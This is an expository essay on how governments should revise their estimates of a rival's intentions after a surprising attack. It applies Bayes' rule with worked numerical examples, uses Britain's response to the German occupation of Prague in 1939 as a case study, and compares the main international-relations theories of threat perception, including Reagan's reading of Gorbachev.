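# How a surprising attack should change a great power's estimate of an adversary's intentions

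## How one event should change a belief about intentions

Threat assessment means judging what a rival state can do and what it intends to do. Governments usually revise this judgement slowly, because most of the evidence is routine, such as troop counts, speeches, trade figures and embassy gossip. Occasionally a rival does something that hardly anyone expected, such as invading a neighbour or showing off a weapon that its opponents thought was years away. Ministers then have to decide, often within days, how much the event reveals about the rival's aims and whether to arm, negotiate or wait. The same question has recently come up over AI systems with abilities that rivals did not expect.

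How unexpected an attack was and how much it reveals about the adversary's aims are separate quantities, and simple probability theory distinguishes them. A government surprised by an attack tends to treat its shock as evidence of malice. The bigger the shock, the more firmly it concludes that the adversary is more dangerous than it had thought. That conclusion is sometimes right.

### Intentions, capabilities and threats

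A state's intentions are its plans for the existing international order. They differ from its capabilities, which are what it is able to do, and from its motives, since a state can plan to seize a province out of greed or fear. The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo (2013), in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, sorts adversaries into three types. An expansionist state is determined to extend its power beyond its borders. An opportunistic state would like a larger share of power but does not actively seek it. It takes gains that require little sacrifice and holds back when the sacrifice looks large. A status quo state wants only to keep its relative position. She adds that the ambitions of an expansionist or opportunistic state may be limited or unlimited, a distinction that matters a good deal for Nazi Germany.

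Outsiders cannot observe a type. They see acts, weapons and words, and have to infer the type from those. What they need in the end is a threat estimate, which has two factors:

threat = (probability that the adversary is able to act) × (probability that it acts if it is able)

Suppose analysts think there is a 30% chance that a rival could land an army on a certain island, and a 10% chance that it would try if it could. Their threat estimate is the product, 3%. The rival then stages an unexpected landing exercise, and the analysts raise the chance that it could land an army to 60%. Their threat estimate doubles to 6%, even though they have not changed their view of the rival's intentions.

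The two factors affect each other. A new capability makes an attack easier or less risky, which makes an opportunist more willing to attack, so the chance that it acts if able can rise while its type stays the same. An attack usually gives evidence about both factors, and an observer who does not separate them may count the same evidence twice.

### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule determines how much a piece of evidence should shift a belief. Jack Zlotnick wrote it in odds form in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*. He was an analyst at the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and took part in its tests of the rule on intelligence problems.

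R = P × L

P is the prior odds, or how strongly the observer favoured one hypothesis over another before the event. Someone who thinks peace is three times as likely as war has prior odds on war of 1 to 3. L is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the event if the first hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the second is true. R is the revised odds, or posterior odds, which become the prior odds for the next piece of evidence.

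Zlotnick's example is a report that foreign troops have moved up to a border. If an analyst judges the move twice as likely when war is imminent as when it is not, L is 2 and the odds on war double. If the move is equally likely either way, L is 1 and the odds don't change, however alarming the move looks. The method appealed to Zlotnick partly because the analyst has to judge whether the enemy is about to attack only once, when he sets the starting odds. After that, he only has to judge how likely each new piece of evidence would be if war were imminent and if it were not, so he need not return to an opinion that he has put on record and may feel bound to defend. New evidence seldom settles the matter. As Zlotnick writes in *A Theorem for Prediction*, accumulating evidence usually just moves a hypothesis up or down the probability scale.

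The procedure is much the same with three types of adversary. The analyst multiplies the prior for each type by the likelihood of the event under that type, adds the products, and divides each product by the total.

Suppose a great power thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival is expansionist, a 50% chance that it is opportunistic and a 30% chance that it is a status quo state. The rival then launches an attack. In any given year, the chance of such an attack was 10% if the rival is expansionist, 4% if it is opportunistic and 1% if it is a status quo state. Multiplying the probability of each type by the chance that it would attack gives 2%, 2% and 0.3%. These add up to 4.3%, the chance the observer should have given the attack beforehand, so the attack is a surprise. The new probability that the rival is expansionist is 2 divided by 4.3, or about 47%, up from 20%.

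Suppose the rival had instead launched attack B, which was rare under every type, with probabilities of 2%, 1.5% and 1%. Multiplying these by the priors gives 0.4%, 0.75% and 0.3%, for a total of 1.45%. Attack B was about a third as probable as A, so it was more surprising, but it raises the probability of "expansionist" only to about 28%.

| Type of rival | Prior | Chance of A | After A | Chance of B | After B |
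|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expansionist | 20% | 10% | 47% | 2% | 28% |
| Opportunistic | 50% | 4% | 47% | 1.5% | 52% |
| Status quo | 30% | 1% | 7% | 1% | 21% |

(Rounding makes the two "after" columns add up to 101%.)

The numbers are illustrative, and nobody can measure such likelihoods for a real state, but the reason for the result does not depend on them. An expansionist was ten times as likely as a status quo state to launch attack A, but only twice as likely to launch attack B. However surprising an attack is, it is evidence of hostility only to the extent that a hostile state was more likely to launch it. An attack that had one chance in ten thousand whatever the rival's type would astonish everybody, but it should not change any belief about which type the rival is.

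After attack A, the "opportunistic" row has the same value as the "expansionist" row. A government that concluded from the attack that it faced a determined aggressor would have overlooked an equally good explanation, that the adversary was opportunistic.

Critics of the method complained that analysts would never agree on the figures. Zlotnick replied that they disagree anyway, and that ordinary prose hides the disagreement. His reply seems fair, but it does not make the figures any better. *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence*, which applied the rule to warning problems in the Middle East, acknowledged many limitations and called that study less satisfying than its other two. The rule is more useful as a check on reasoning than as a source of forecasts.

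### What a surprise does show

A surprising event can reveal faults in the observer's own estimate. If a government gave an event one chance in seventy and it happens, either something unlikely has occurred or the government's estimate was faulty. It may have misjudged the likelihoods, or its intelligence service may have missed the preparations. The most awkward possibility is that it considered too few hypotheses, because Bayes' rule only divides probability among the explanations already under consideration.

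Suppose the observer of attack B had never considered that local commanders might be acting without orders. Suppose also that this explanation deserved a 2% chance at the outset and, if true, gave the attack an even chance of happening. Once the observer includes it, its probability after the attack is about 41%, and the probability of "expansionist" falls to about 16%. So a great surprise can rightly lower the estimate of a government's hostility. The less probable an event was under the familiar explanations, the more probability it can shift to neglected ones.

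Analysts can also be surprised without being careless. Zlotnick describes a big power that threatens a small neighbour for weeks and then moves troops to the frontier. By then nobody believes the big power will leave its neighbour alone, so "no invasion" has come to mean "extreme pressure short of invasion". Troop movements are almost as likely under that hypothesis as under invasion, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the analyst's odds barely move. The invasion still comes as a shock, although in hindsight the troop movements look like an obvious warning.

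How much an observer can learn from the surprise depends on who caused it. If the adversary hid its preparations and gave false assurances, the observer can ask how likely each type of adversary would be to do so. The answer will often separate an expansionist from an opportunist only weakly, since anyone who plans an attack has reason to hide it. But the concealment counts against the idea that the attack was an accident or an improvisation, and it makes the adversary's next assurance less credible. If the signs were in plain view and the observer neglected them, the surprise is due to the observer's own lapse and adds no evidence of hostility.

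Both causes can operate together. In the summer of 1962, before photographs confirmed that there were Soviet missiles in Cuba, Soviet leaders gave public assurances that their military aid to the island was purely defensive. Meanwhile, Cuban refugees reported seeing objects that looked like medium-range missiles near Havana. Zlotnick suggests that an analyst who doubted these reports may well have done so because he could not believe that Moscow would do anything so foolish. He would then have been judging the evidence by his opinion of the hypothesis. Zlotnick also warns that assurances can become outdated, because governments make new decisions. A broken promise is deception only if the government was lying when it made the promise, and it may have changed its mind later.

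### Belief and precaution

A government can have good reason to act on a threat that it thinks is unlikely. A precaution that costs a tenth of the loss it would prevent is worth taking whenever the chance of that loss is above 10%. An event that raises the estimate from 5% to 12% therefore reverses the decision, even though the government still puts the odds against an attack at more than seven to one. That change in the estimate requires only modest evidence, with a likelihood ratio of about 2.6. A move from 30% to 70% reverses the government's view of the adversary but does not change this decision, because the precaution was already worth taking at 30%.

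How much a great power changes its policy is therefore poor evidence of how much its beliefs have changed. The decision to take a precaution also depends on how the adversary will react. If the adversary will see the precaution as a threat and respond in kind, a higher probability of hostile intent is needed to justify it.

### Prague, March 1939

On 15 March 1939 German troops occupied Bohemia and Moravia, the Czech part of Czechoslovakia, and entered Prague. Less than six months earlier, at Munich, Britain, France and Italy had agreed to let Germany take the Sudetenland, the border region where most of the country's German speakers lived. Adolf Hitler had called it his last territorial claim in Europe.

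The British government was divided over how far German aims went. Some thought Hitler wanted to bring German speakers into a single state and would then stop, while others thought he wanted to dominate Europe. Germany's earlier moves had done little to settle the question. It had sent troops into the Rhineland, its own demilitarised western territory, in March 1936, annexed German-speaking Austria in March 1938 and taken the Sudetenland that autumn. Someone who held the limited view could explain each of these steps about as well as someone who did not, so the likelihood ratios were not far above 1.

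Nobody could explain Prague that way, because Hitler had absorbed eight million non-Germans into the Reich, by the historian Robert Self's count. If an observer had given the domination hypothesis a 25% chance, and thought the occupation ten times as probable under it as under the limited aim, the odds of domination would have risen from 1:3 to 10:3, or about 77%. These figures are illustrative too, but a high ratio is hard to avoid, because Neville Chamberlain, the prime minister, had committed himself to one in advance. In March 1938 he told ministers that seizing all of Czechoslovakia would not fit Hitler's policy, which he understood as bringing Germans into the Reich and leaving other nationalities out. That September he told them the crucial question was whether Hitler was speaking the truth when he called the Sudetenland a racial matter. Yarhi-Milo quotes both statements from the ministerial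 minutes.

The British government also learned little about German strength from the occupation. Chamberlain held that no outside power could have saved Czechoslovakia even in 1938. Nearly everything the government learned was about German intentions.

It was less clear whether the occupation of Prague showed Hitler to be an expansionist or a very ambitious opportunist. Slovakia had declared independence the day before, and the Czech president, Emil Hácha, had signed a document in Berlin that placed his people in German hands, so Germany could take the country at little risk. But two days after the occupation, Chamberlain pointed out that German troops were already moving before Hitler received Hácha, and he suggested that outsiders had stirred up the disorders that served as the pretext (*In Search of Peace*, 1939). German records support the expansionist reading. On 21 October 1938, three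 weeks after Munich, Hitler ordered his armed forces to prepare for the liquidation of what remained of the Czech state.

British officials changed their minds about Hitler at different times and for different reasons. Robert Vansittart, the senior official at the Foreign Office, had concluded by mid-1934 that Hitler was determined to revise the order in Eastern Europe soon. He relied on Hitler's writings, German broadcasts and teaching, and the militarisation of German society. Anthony Eden, then foreign secretary, took the remilitarisation of the Rhineland as a sign that Germany would not respect treaties. His successor, Lord Halifax, changed his mind during the Sudeten crisis. On 25 September 1938 he told the Cabinet that Hitler was dictating terms as though he had won a war without fighting it. By 20 December a Foreign Office paper was describing Britain as Hitler's "Enemy No. 1".

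Chamberlain did not change his view of Hitler's intentions. He met Hitler three times in September 1938, and after the first meeting he wrote to his sister that he had the impression of a man who would keep his word. By the logic of the likelihood ratio this was weak evidence, because Hitler would have offered assurances whether or not he meant to stop at the Sudetenland. Over the winter, intelligence reports indicated that Hitler was seriously considering an attack on the West. Halifax thought the reports too consistent to ignore, but Chamberlain said of a German bid to dominate the world by force, in a speech at Birmingham on 28 January 1939, "I cannot believe that any such challenge is intended". He preferred the word of Nevile Henderson, his ambassador in Berlin, who wrote on 18 February that Hitler had no adventures in mind.

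The surprise at Prague therefore had two causes. Hitler had broken explicit assurances, and Chamberlain had discounted warnings all winter. Those warnings concerned the west rather than Prague, but they too bore on how far German aims went.

The British Cabinet's *Conclusions of a Meeting of the Cabinet* (1939), the minutes from the morning of the occupation, show ministers drawing different conclusions from the same facts. Leslie Hore-Belisha, the war secretary, said that Hitler had so far incorporated only Germans, and that rule over non-Germans began a "new and second phase". Halifax thought it significant that Germany had, for the first time, used its shock tactics to dominate non-Germans. Chamberlain thought the fundamental fact was that the state whose frontiers Britain had undertaken to guarantee had broken up. He also thought that Hitler had missed his military triumph in the autumn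 and that the occupation was more symbolic than it looked. He accepted that Germany might have engineered the break-up, but added that the guarantee did not cover "moral pressure". The Cabinet postponed a trade minister's visit to Berlin and did not recall the ambassador.

That afternoon Chamberlain told the House of Commons that the guarantee no longer bound the government (Hansard, 1939). He also observed that Germany was for the first time occupying territory inhabited by people with whom it had no racial connection. This fact was diagnostic of Germany's intentions, but he did not draw the inference. He asked the House not to let the event turn Britain from its search for peace.

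He came much closer on 17 March, again at Birmingham. He said there had been "something to be said" for the German moves into the Rhineland, Austria and the Sudetenland, but that week's events seemed to fall into a different category. He asked whether this was a step towards dominating the world by force, but declined to answer that night. On 18 March he told the Cabinet that he had "come definitely to the conclusion" that Britain could not go on negotiating with the Nazi regime on the old basis, and that none of its leaders' assurances were reliable. At the same meeting Halifax said the real issue was Germany's attempt at world domination.

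Three days was not a long delay, and Chamberlain could fairly say that he had had only partial information on 15 March. His judgment over the winter is harder to defend, because he let easily made assurances sustain a belief that the warnings should already have weakened. That helps to explain why the belief collapsed so suddenly. The occupation was strong evidence in itself, and it also cancelled the evidence on the other side, since none of Germany's earlier promises could now be relied on. In May, according to a press report in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive, he told the Commons that the contradiction with Germany's assurances had disturbed the public even more than the annexation had. Yarhi-Milo also gives weight to personal humiliation, which fits her theory that leaders attend selectively to vivid information.

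In the same week as Prague, a story also reached London that Germany had given Romania an economic ultimatum. British dispatches in a CIA file show that Bucharest denied it, and The Spectator's *The Danger to Rumania* (1939) judged on 24 March that the report "went beyond the facts". The story was circulating when the Cabinet met on 18 March, so a false report may have caused some of the change in mood. Zlotnick's point about the Cuban refugees applies here in reverse, because once Prague had made the worst hypothesis plausible, a doubtful report that fitted it became easier to believe.

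In July 1937 Henderson wrote that he would not believe Germany had aggressive aims against Britain unless it went back on the 1935 agreement limiting the size of its navy. The British government's *The British War Blue Book* documents that Germany denounced the agreement on 27 April 1939, six weeks after it occupied Prague. By then Britain had promised to defend Poland, which gave even a Germany with limited aims a reason to denounce it. The denunciation was therefore much weaker evidence of aggressive aims than it might have been in 1937.

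The Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the three armed services, reasoned differently. Political intelligence was the Foreign Office's business, and they rarely discussed German aims. Yarhi-Milo finds that when they did, they inferred those aims from the pace of rearmament and the military balance. In the autumn of 1936, they realised that Germany was building for superiority, not just parity, and judged its intentions more hostile. In late 1937 they thought a German land offensive unlikely before 1939–40, because the army would not be strong enough. In April 1938 they judged that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942. During the Sudeten crisis they did not believe that Germany wanted all of Czechoslovakia.

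In their threat estimate, the Chiefs inferred the chance that Germany would act from the chance that it could. An observer who reasons this way learns little from an event such as the occupation of Prague, which gave information about Germany's aims. Yarhi-Milo records no revision that the Chiefs made because of the occupation.

Britain, meanwhile, had for months been preparing for a war that Chamberlain thought unlikely. *From Munich to Prague* (Peden, 2022) describes policy after Munich as resting on his persistent hope that Hitler wanted peaceful change. Defence spending still rose rapidly. In the January speech, Chamberlain said he could not believe in a German challenge, but he also announced a first order of 100,000 tons of steel for air-raid shelters. The order was consistent with his belief, because shelters are worth building even at a fairly low probability of war.

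The guarantee to Poland followed the same logic but was a much larger commitment. On 17 March Chamberlain was still unwilling to take on new and unspecified commitments. On 31 March he told the Commons that the government had no official confirmation of rumours of an attack on Poland and should not be taken as accepting them, but in the same statement he promised Poland all the support in Britain's power if its independence came under threat. By the time Britain and France were working out terms with Poland, Halifax had gone further and believed that war was inevitable sooner or later and that Britain should face it now, according to a telegram published by the US State Department. The promise surprised Ivan Maisky, the Soviet ambassador in London, who had not thought that Chamberlain would make any firm commitment in Eastern Europe, according to a remark that opens the Foreign Office Historians'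 *What's the context?* (2019).

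## What the main theories of threat perception expect after a surprising act

To use Bayes' rule, an analyst has to judge how much more likely an expansionist state was than a status quo state to attack. Scholars of international relations disagree about what evidence should inform that judgement. Some look at weapons, others look at costly acts, and a few think no evidence about intentions is reliable enough.

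Some theorists work out what a sensible government should conclude from an event, and assume that real governments come reasonably close. Others describe what governments actually conclude, sensible or not. If an adversary gives up something valuable and a minister ignores the concession, a theory of the first kind has failed to describe that minister, though it may still be good advice.

### Assuming the worst

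John Mearsheimer's *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001) is the main statement of offensive realism. It starts from the fact that states have no higher authority to protect them. Mearsheimer argues that a great power cannot be sure what its rivals want, so it has to assume the worst and judge how aggressive they can be by how strong they are. He thinks great powers do behave this way and that it is prudent for them to do so.

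According to offensive realism, a great power should learn little about its rival's aims from a surprising attack, because it had already assumed that they were bad. It may learn a good deal about how well the rival's army fights. A new weapon matters more because it changes the balance of power, and the great power should respond by seeking more arms and allies, whoever the rival is. The theory therefore implies that a weapons test should alarm a government more than an attack does, at least when the attack leaves the balance unchanged, which is roughly the reverse of what most people would expect.

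Rosato (2014), in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers*, defends this pessimism. He holds that neither a state's domestic character nor its behaviour is a reliable guide to its intentions. His policy brief based on the article, International Security's *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*, reviews the evidence a government might use. Even in a democracy, only a handful of people know the state's plans for using force, and they can lie about them. Knowing the state's goals would not help much, because a state that wants only security may plan to get it by eliminating its rivals. Deep arms cuts would be informative, but great powers rarely make them because cuts leave them vulnerable. Defensive weapons might reassure, but delegates at the 1932 World Disarmament Conference could not agree on which weapons were defensive. Aggressors have reason to look peaceful,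 and peaceful states may want to look fierce to deter attack. Intentions also change when leaders, technology or alliances change.

Rosato makes a limited exception for past acts, which can be informative if the same leader, with the same goals, faces the same domestic and international circumstances. By that test, an attack is most informative in the weeks after it happens and becomes less so each year after.

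Rosato shows that great powers cannot be confident about each other's intentions, but a government can remain unsure and still learn something. In the historical record, Yarhi-Milo also finds that leaders treat estimating intentions as a central task and do not always assume the worst. Four scholars, including Charles Glaser and Andrew Kydd, replied to Rosato in *Correspondence* (Glaser, Kydd and colleagues 2015).

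In a later book, Rosato answers the historical point by arguing that even supposedly trusting pairs, such as Britain and the United States during their rapprochement or the two superpowers at the end of the Cold War, mistrusted each other and struggled for advantage. But a state may take precautions against a rival it thinks is probably peaceful, so the struggle for advantage is weaker evidence of mistrust than his argument requires.

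### Reading aims from weapons

Glaser, in *Rational Theory of International Politics* (2010), argues that a government can learn about a rival's motives from the arms it buys. Weapons are expensive, and a contented state would rather spend the money on something else. A state that buys more than its defence seems to require is therefore more likely to want to expand. Fear is a less convincing explanation when the stronger side adds to its lead.

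A surprising attack should change a government's view of the attacker's aims mainly when it reveals forces that nobody knew about. A capability demonstration should change that view more than an attack does, because it exposes years of hidden spending. The government then has to judge whether a frightened state would have bought the same capability.

The main weakness of inferring a state's intentions from its arms is that a merely insecure state would often have built the same ones. Glaser therefore argues that observers should discount the arms an insecure state would want and draw conclusions from the rest. That is sound advice, but it requires an estimate of the rival's fears, which are about as hard to observe as its ambitions. Intelligence agencies have also made the inference badly. American agencies overestimated Soviet strategic forces in the 1980s, and Yarhi-Milo thinks this contributed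 to their overstating Soviet hostility. They sometimes reasoned in a circle, using assumptions about Soviet intentions to estimate Soviet forces and then using those estimates to infer Soviet intentions.

Scholars still dispute which evidence to use in judging China's intentions. *Correspondence* (Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues 2026) presents opposing views of a study that concluded from China's official statements that its intentions have not changed. One reply is that, even if China's goals are the same, its military activity and tolerance of risk have grown along with its capabilities.

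### Costly acts and the threshold for trust

James Fearon, in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), starts from the premise that words are weak evidence of intentions, since an aggressor can promise peace as easily as any other state. An act is informative when one type of state would lose more by taking it than another would. Fearon distinguishes two ways of making an act costly. A state can sink costs by spending resources up front that it can't recover, as when it mobilises troops. Or it can tie its hands by arranging to face a penalty later if it breaks its word, as when a leader makes a public commitment that voters would punish him for abandoning.

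An invasion commits lives and money that the attacker cannot recover, so theorists of this school expect it to raise the estimate of the attacker's hostility. The size of the increase should depend on the losses the attacker expected. *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?* (Jervis 2001) mentions the North Korean attack of 1950, which Western leaders took as evidence that Stalin would run high risks, though he had approved it only because he felt sure that the United States would not resist. A demonstration of capability, such as a weapons test, is weaker evidence of a state's aims, because a state that is content with its position can usually afford one too.

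Kydd's *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) connects such signals to a decision in which two states each choose whether to cooperate or arm. A trustworthy state prefers mutual cooperation to taking advantage of the other side, while an untrustworthy one prefers to take advantage. Neither state knows which kind the other is.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the threshold works. Suppose that a trustworthy state values the four possible outcomes as follows.

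| | Rival cooperates | Rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| It cooperates | 10 | 1 |
| It arms | 8 | 4 |

Let p be the probability that the rival is trustworthy, and suppose a trustworthy rival will cooperate and an untrustworthy one will arm. Cooperation is then worth 10p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 9p, and arming is worth 8p + 4(1 − p), or 4 + 4p. The two are equal when p is 60%, so the state should cooperate if p is higher and arm if it is lower.

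Suppose the state is 70% confident that its rival is trustworthy, and the rival launches an attack that an untrustworthy state would be three times as likely to launch as a trustworthy one. The odds of trustworthiness fall from 7:3 to 7:9, or about 44%, and cooperation ends. A border incident with a ratio of only 1.3 would have lowered confidence to 64% and left the policy unchanged. If the state had started at 90%, it would still have been 75% confident after the full attack and would have kept cooperating. Two governments can therefore interpret the same attack in the same way but respond differently because they began with different levels of trust.

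In this model, a capability demonstration instead changes how much trust cooperation requires. Suppose it shows that the rival could do far more damage to a state that had lowered its guard, so that the worst outcome is worth −11 instead of 1. The threshold rises from 60% to about 88%. A government that sees a 70% chance that the rival is trustworthy should now stop cooperating, although it has learned nothing about the rival's aims.

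Trust can also recover. A concession that was three times as probable from a trustworthy state as from an untrustworthy one would bring the estimate from 44% back to 70%. The concession has to give up enough that an untrustworthy state would not make it, but not so much that a trustworthy state would not dare to.

This reasoning assumes that the observer can recognise a costly act, but officials often disagree about which acts are costly and what they reveal. A defender of the theory can answer that it shows how much an act ought to count, and that a minister who ignores a good signal is making a mistake. That answer supports using the theory as advice, but it is less helpful to a government that wants to know whether its next concession will have any effect.

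### Threat and fear

Stephen Walt argued in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987) that states choose whom to ally against according to threat, which depends on a rival's total resources, its nearness, its offensive power and how aggressive its intentions look. Unlike a theory based on power alone, this explains why the states of Western Europe sided with the United States against the Soviet Union, which was weaker but nearer.

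After a surprising attack, Walt would expect the attacker's neighbours to ally more closely, because its intentions look more hostile and its offensive power may look greater. A capability demonstration should have a similar but smaller effect, concentrated among the states the weapon can reach. Critics complain that Walt's theory relies so heavily on perceived intentions that almost any alliance will fit it after the fact. Walt's defenders can point out that distance and offensive power are measurable in advance, so the theory's predictions can be shown to be wrong. But Walt largely takes perceived intentions as given and says little about how a single act changes them.

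In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Robert Jervis contrasted two models of conflict. In the deterrence model, the rival is an aggressor who probes for weakness and takes concessions as permission to go further. In the spiral model, both sides mainly want to be safe, but they are caught in a security dilemma, in which each arms for its own protection and frightens the other into doing the same.

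Someone who holds the deterrence model will see an attack as a test of resolve, and will think that a weak answer invites the next one. Someone who holds the spiral model will ask what the attacker was afraid of. If the rival builds a new weapon, the first will want to match it quickly, while the second will worry that matching it will confirm the rival's fears.

The event alone is seldom enough to choose between these theories. In his essay on the Cold War, Jervis writes that the same hostile actions can come from the hope of gain or from the fear of loss. If behaviour alone revealed the motive, governments would presumably notice when they were in a security dilemma and try to get out of it. He suggests that historians look for evidence in the archives instead. If fear drove a conflict, the records should show leaders who regretted the strife, saw their own acts as defensive and would have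 welcomed measures to stabilise the situation.

Even with access to the archives, an observer can misjudge whether a state's motives were offensive or defensive, because the answer depends on how far back one traces its reasons. Jervis gives the example of the missiles that Nikita Khrushchev sent to Cuba in 1962. One immediate purpose seems to have been to put pressure on the Western position in West Berlin, which was offensive. But Khrushchev cared about Berlin largely because he wanted to keep nuclear weapons out of West Germany and shore up the East German regime, which were mostly defensive aims. An observer who correctly identified his intentions could therefore still be wrong about his motives.

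If the rival is an aggressor, the reassurance that the spiral model recommends will weaken the state that offers it. Jervis accepts this, and suggests that states guard against exploitation and be ready to respond to hostility as well as to friendship. He also describes a "deep" security dilemma, in which a state is so insecure that no reasonable concession would satisfy it. Conciliating such a state would be as useless as appeasing an aggressor, even though its motives are defensive.

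### Fitting the evidence to the belief

Jervis's 1976 book also describes how people fit new information to what they already believe. He thinks some of this is reasonable, because nobody could make sense of ambiguous reports without prior beliefs. It becomes a fault when people interpret any evidence at all as consistent with what they believe.

Two people can both follow Bayes' rule and still disagree, so differing conclusions alone do not show bias. Suppose two ministers both think that an attack was four times as probable from an expansionist state as from a non-expansionist one. If one was 60% confident beforehand that the attacker was expansionist, that minister should now be 86% confident. If the other started at 20%, that minister should now be at 50%. Yarhi-Milo identifies a better test of bias, which is whether two observers with the same starting belief and the same uncertainty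 respond alike to the same costly signal. If they do not, something other than the evidence is affecting their judgment.

Jervis expected evidence to have more effect when it arrives all at once. People can explain away small signs one at a time, but a single large event that combines them is harder to explain away. A surprising attack should therefore change minds that a slow accumulation of warnings had not, as happened with Chamberlain in March 1939. A demonstration of capability is easier to fit into existing beliefs, since hawks can interpret it as preparation for war and doves as deterrence.

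This flexibility is a problem for the theory too. If people keep their beliefs until the evidence is overwhelming, and the only sign that it was overwhelming is that they changed their minds, the theory fits every outcome. Jervis's point about timing is useful because it can be tested. The same information should change fewer minds when it arrives in pieces than when it arrives all at once.

*Motivated Reasoning and Intelligence* (Mei 2025) also challenges the usual diagnosis. In its model, a government decides how much effort to put into verifying what it hears, and dismissing a pessimistic signal can be rational. For example, suppose an intelligence service gives a warning in 90% of the years when an attack is coming and in 30% of the years when none is. A leader who starts with a 5% estimate of the chance of an attack should raise it only to about 14% on hearing the warning, so if he still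 thinks peace is likely, he is not necessarily fooling himself.

Jonathan Mercer argues in *Reputation and International Politics* (1996) that observers attribute unwelcome acts to an actor's character and welcome ones to its circumstances. They think a rival attacks because it is aggressive and holds back because it has no choice. Mercer tested the idea on crises before the First World War and concluded that an adversary can easily acquire a reputation for being resolute but hardly ever for being weak. After a surprising attack, he would expect observers to judge the adversary much more hostile than before. Observers should also attribute a rival's new weapon to ambition, since it is unwelcome too.

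Mercer's account implies that a state's view of its rival can worsen but not improve, since bad acts count against the rival and good acts do not count in its favour. Chamberlain does not fit this account easily, because he first explained the occupation of Prague by circumstances. Mercer's defenders could reply that Chamberlain switched to a dispositional explanation within three days. If so, the case fits the general tendency Mercer describes but not his precise prediction.

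Daryl Press doubts that past acts matter much. In *Calculating Credibility* (2005) he studied the crises of the 1930s, the Berlin crises and the Cuban missile crisis, and concluded that leaders judge whether an opponent will carry out a threat by its present power and the interests it has at stake. If he is right, observers of a surprising attack will ask whether the attacker has the strength and motive to attack in the next case, rather than assume that it will attack again because it did so once. A demonstration of capability should influence them more, because it changes their estimate of the state's strength.

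The usual counterexample is Hitler, who told his commanders in August 1939 that his enemies were little worms and that he had seen them at Munich. Press answers that most of Hitler's reasons for expecting Britain and France to stay out concerned their military weakness. Press's theory is also narrower than the others, because it concerns whether a state will carry out a particular threat in a crisis. A state can be credible in that sense whether it wants conquest or only to keep what it has.

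### How Reagan read Gorbachev

According to Yarhi-Milo's selective attention thesis, nobody can attend to everything, so leaders and intelligence services focus on different information. Leaders notice information that fits their own theories of how states behave, and information that is vivid, which she defines as concrete, personal and emotionally engaging. Intelligence services rely on what they measure best, usually weapons. After a surprising attack, leaders should therefore divide according to their earlier views, and those who feel personally deceived may change most, as Jimmy Carter did after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The services should change their estimates little unless the attack alters their count of the adversary's forces. After a capability demonstration, the services should revise more than leaders do, unless the demonstration is vivid enough to impress everybody.

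Her study covers British views of Nazi Germany in the 1930s and American views of the Soviet Union under Jimmy Carter and in Ronald Reagan's second term. She drew on more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports and interviewed former officials. In each case she checked whether views of the adversary changed when a theory predicted they would, and whether officials cited the kind of evidence that is important under that theory. She also compared the leaders with their intelligence services. She did not assess whether the estimates were correct, and all the observers in her cases were Western democracies.

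The Reagan case separates the theories well because Soviet weapons suggested hostile aims while Soviet behaviour suggested less hostile ones. Until late 1989 American defence officials saw no significant decline in Soviet military power, so anybody who judged Soviet aims by Soviet forces should have continued to think those aims were hostile. But Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985, made a series of concessions that involved substantial sacrifices. In 1987 he accepted a treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles that required larger cuts from the Soviet Union than from the United States. In 1988 Soviet troops began to leave Afghanistan, and he proposed contested elections with secret ballots, term limits and independent courts.

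Reagan called the Soviet Union an evil empire in 1983, and in December 1985 he still believed that Gorbachev was pursuing traditional Soviet goals. He began to reconsider in 1987, and after a summit in Moscow in May 1988 he said that the phrase belonged to "another time, another era". George Shultz, his secretary of state, changed his mind over the same period. Both treated the withdrawal from Afghanistan and the political reforms as strong evidence, much as Fearon and Kydd would advise.

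But Reagan also gave other reasons. He met Gorbachev at four summits, came to like him and cited his personal impressions as evidence of Soviet intentions. He was also impressed when people whose names he had privately given to Gorbachev began to receive exit permits, though this was a small concession for the Soviet Union. Jack Matlock, Reagan's ambassador in Moscow, recalled that Reagan and Shultz relied on their personal impressions and instincts once the meetings had started.

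Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary until late 1987, saw the same record and did not change his view. He wrote in 1990 that neither the missile treaty nor the withdrawal from Afghanistan meant that the Soviet Union had given up its aggressive designs. The intelligence agencies attributed Gorbachev's concessions to economic weakness and his wish to slow American rearmament. They did not revise their view of Soviet objectives until mid-1989, and in an estimate published five days after the fall of the Berlin Wall they still warned of a possible unprovoked attack on Western Europe. Weinberger and the agencies put welcome acts down to tactics or necessity, as Mercer would predict, whereas Reagan, contrary to that prediction, credited Gorbachev's character.

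Yarhi-Milo concludes that the theory of costly behaviour has moderate support in this case, and that inference from weapons explains the agencies' assessments but not the president's. Moderate support is a poor result for the behaviour theory, because she had regarded this case as an easy test. If concessions on that scale did not register with a defence secretary, the cost of a signal is not enough to make observers treat it as evidence of intentions.

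Yarhi-Milo's own theory has weak points too. Global Policy's *Book Review* of her 2014 book reports that she considers the Reagan years the easiest case for the selective attention thesis as well, so its success there counts for less. The review also notes that personal impressions left Chamberlain's view unchanged but moved Carter and Reagan in opposite directions. An analyst may therefore be able to use vividness to predict which evidence a leader will notice, but not what the leader will conclude from it. Yarhi-Milo concedes that she cannot predict when someone will change his mind, though she can say who is likely to change first, given their initial beliefs.

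The warmth of the summits was weak evidence of Soviet intentions, because a Soviet leader who wanted to deceive Reagan would also have cultivated his friendship. Hitler's assurances to Chamberlain had been weak evidence for the same reason. The scrapped missiles and departing troops were much stronger evidence, and could have justified most of Reagan's change of view on their own.

### What experiments add

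Archives cannot show what the same leader would have thought without the signal. Survey experiments allow that comparison because researchers randomly assign the information each participant receives. *The Price of Peace* (2020), by Joshua Kertzer, Brian Rathbun and Nina Srinivasan Rathbun, reports two such experiments with members of the American public on the 2015 agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme. People who needed reassurance least were the most likely to revise their beliefs in response to a costly signal, and signals that should have brought opinions together increased the differences between them.

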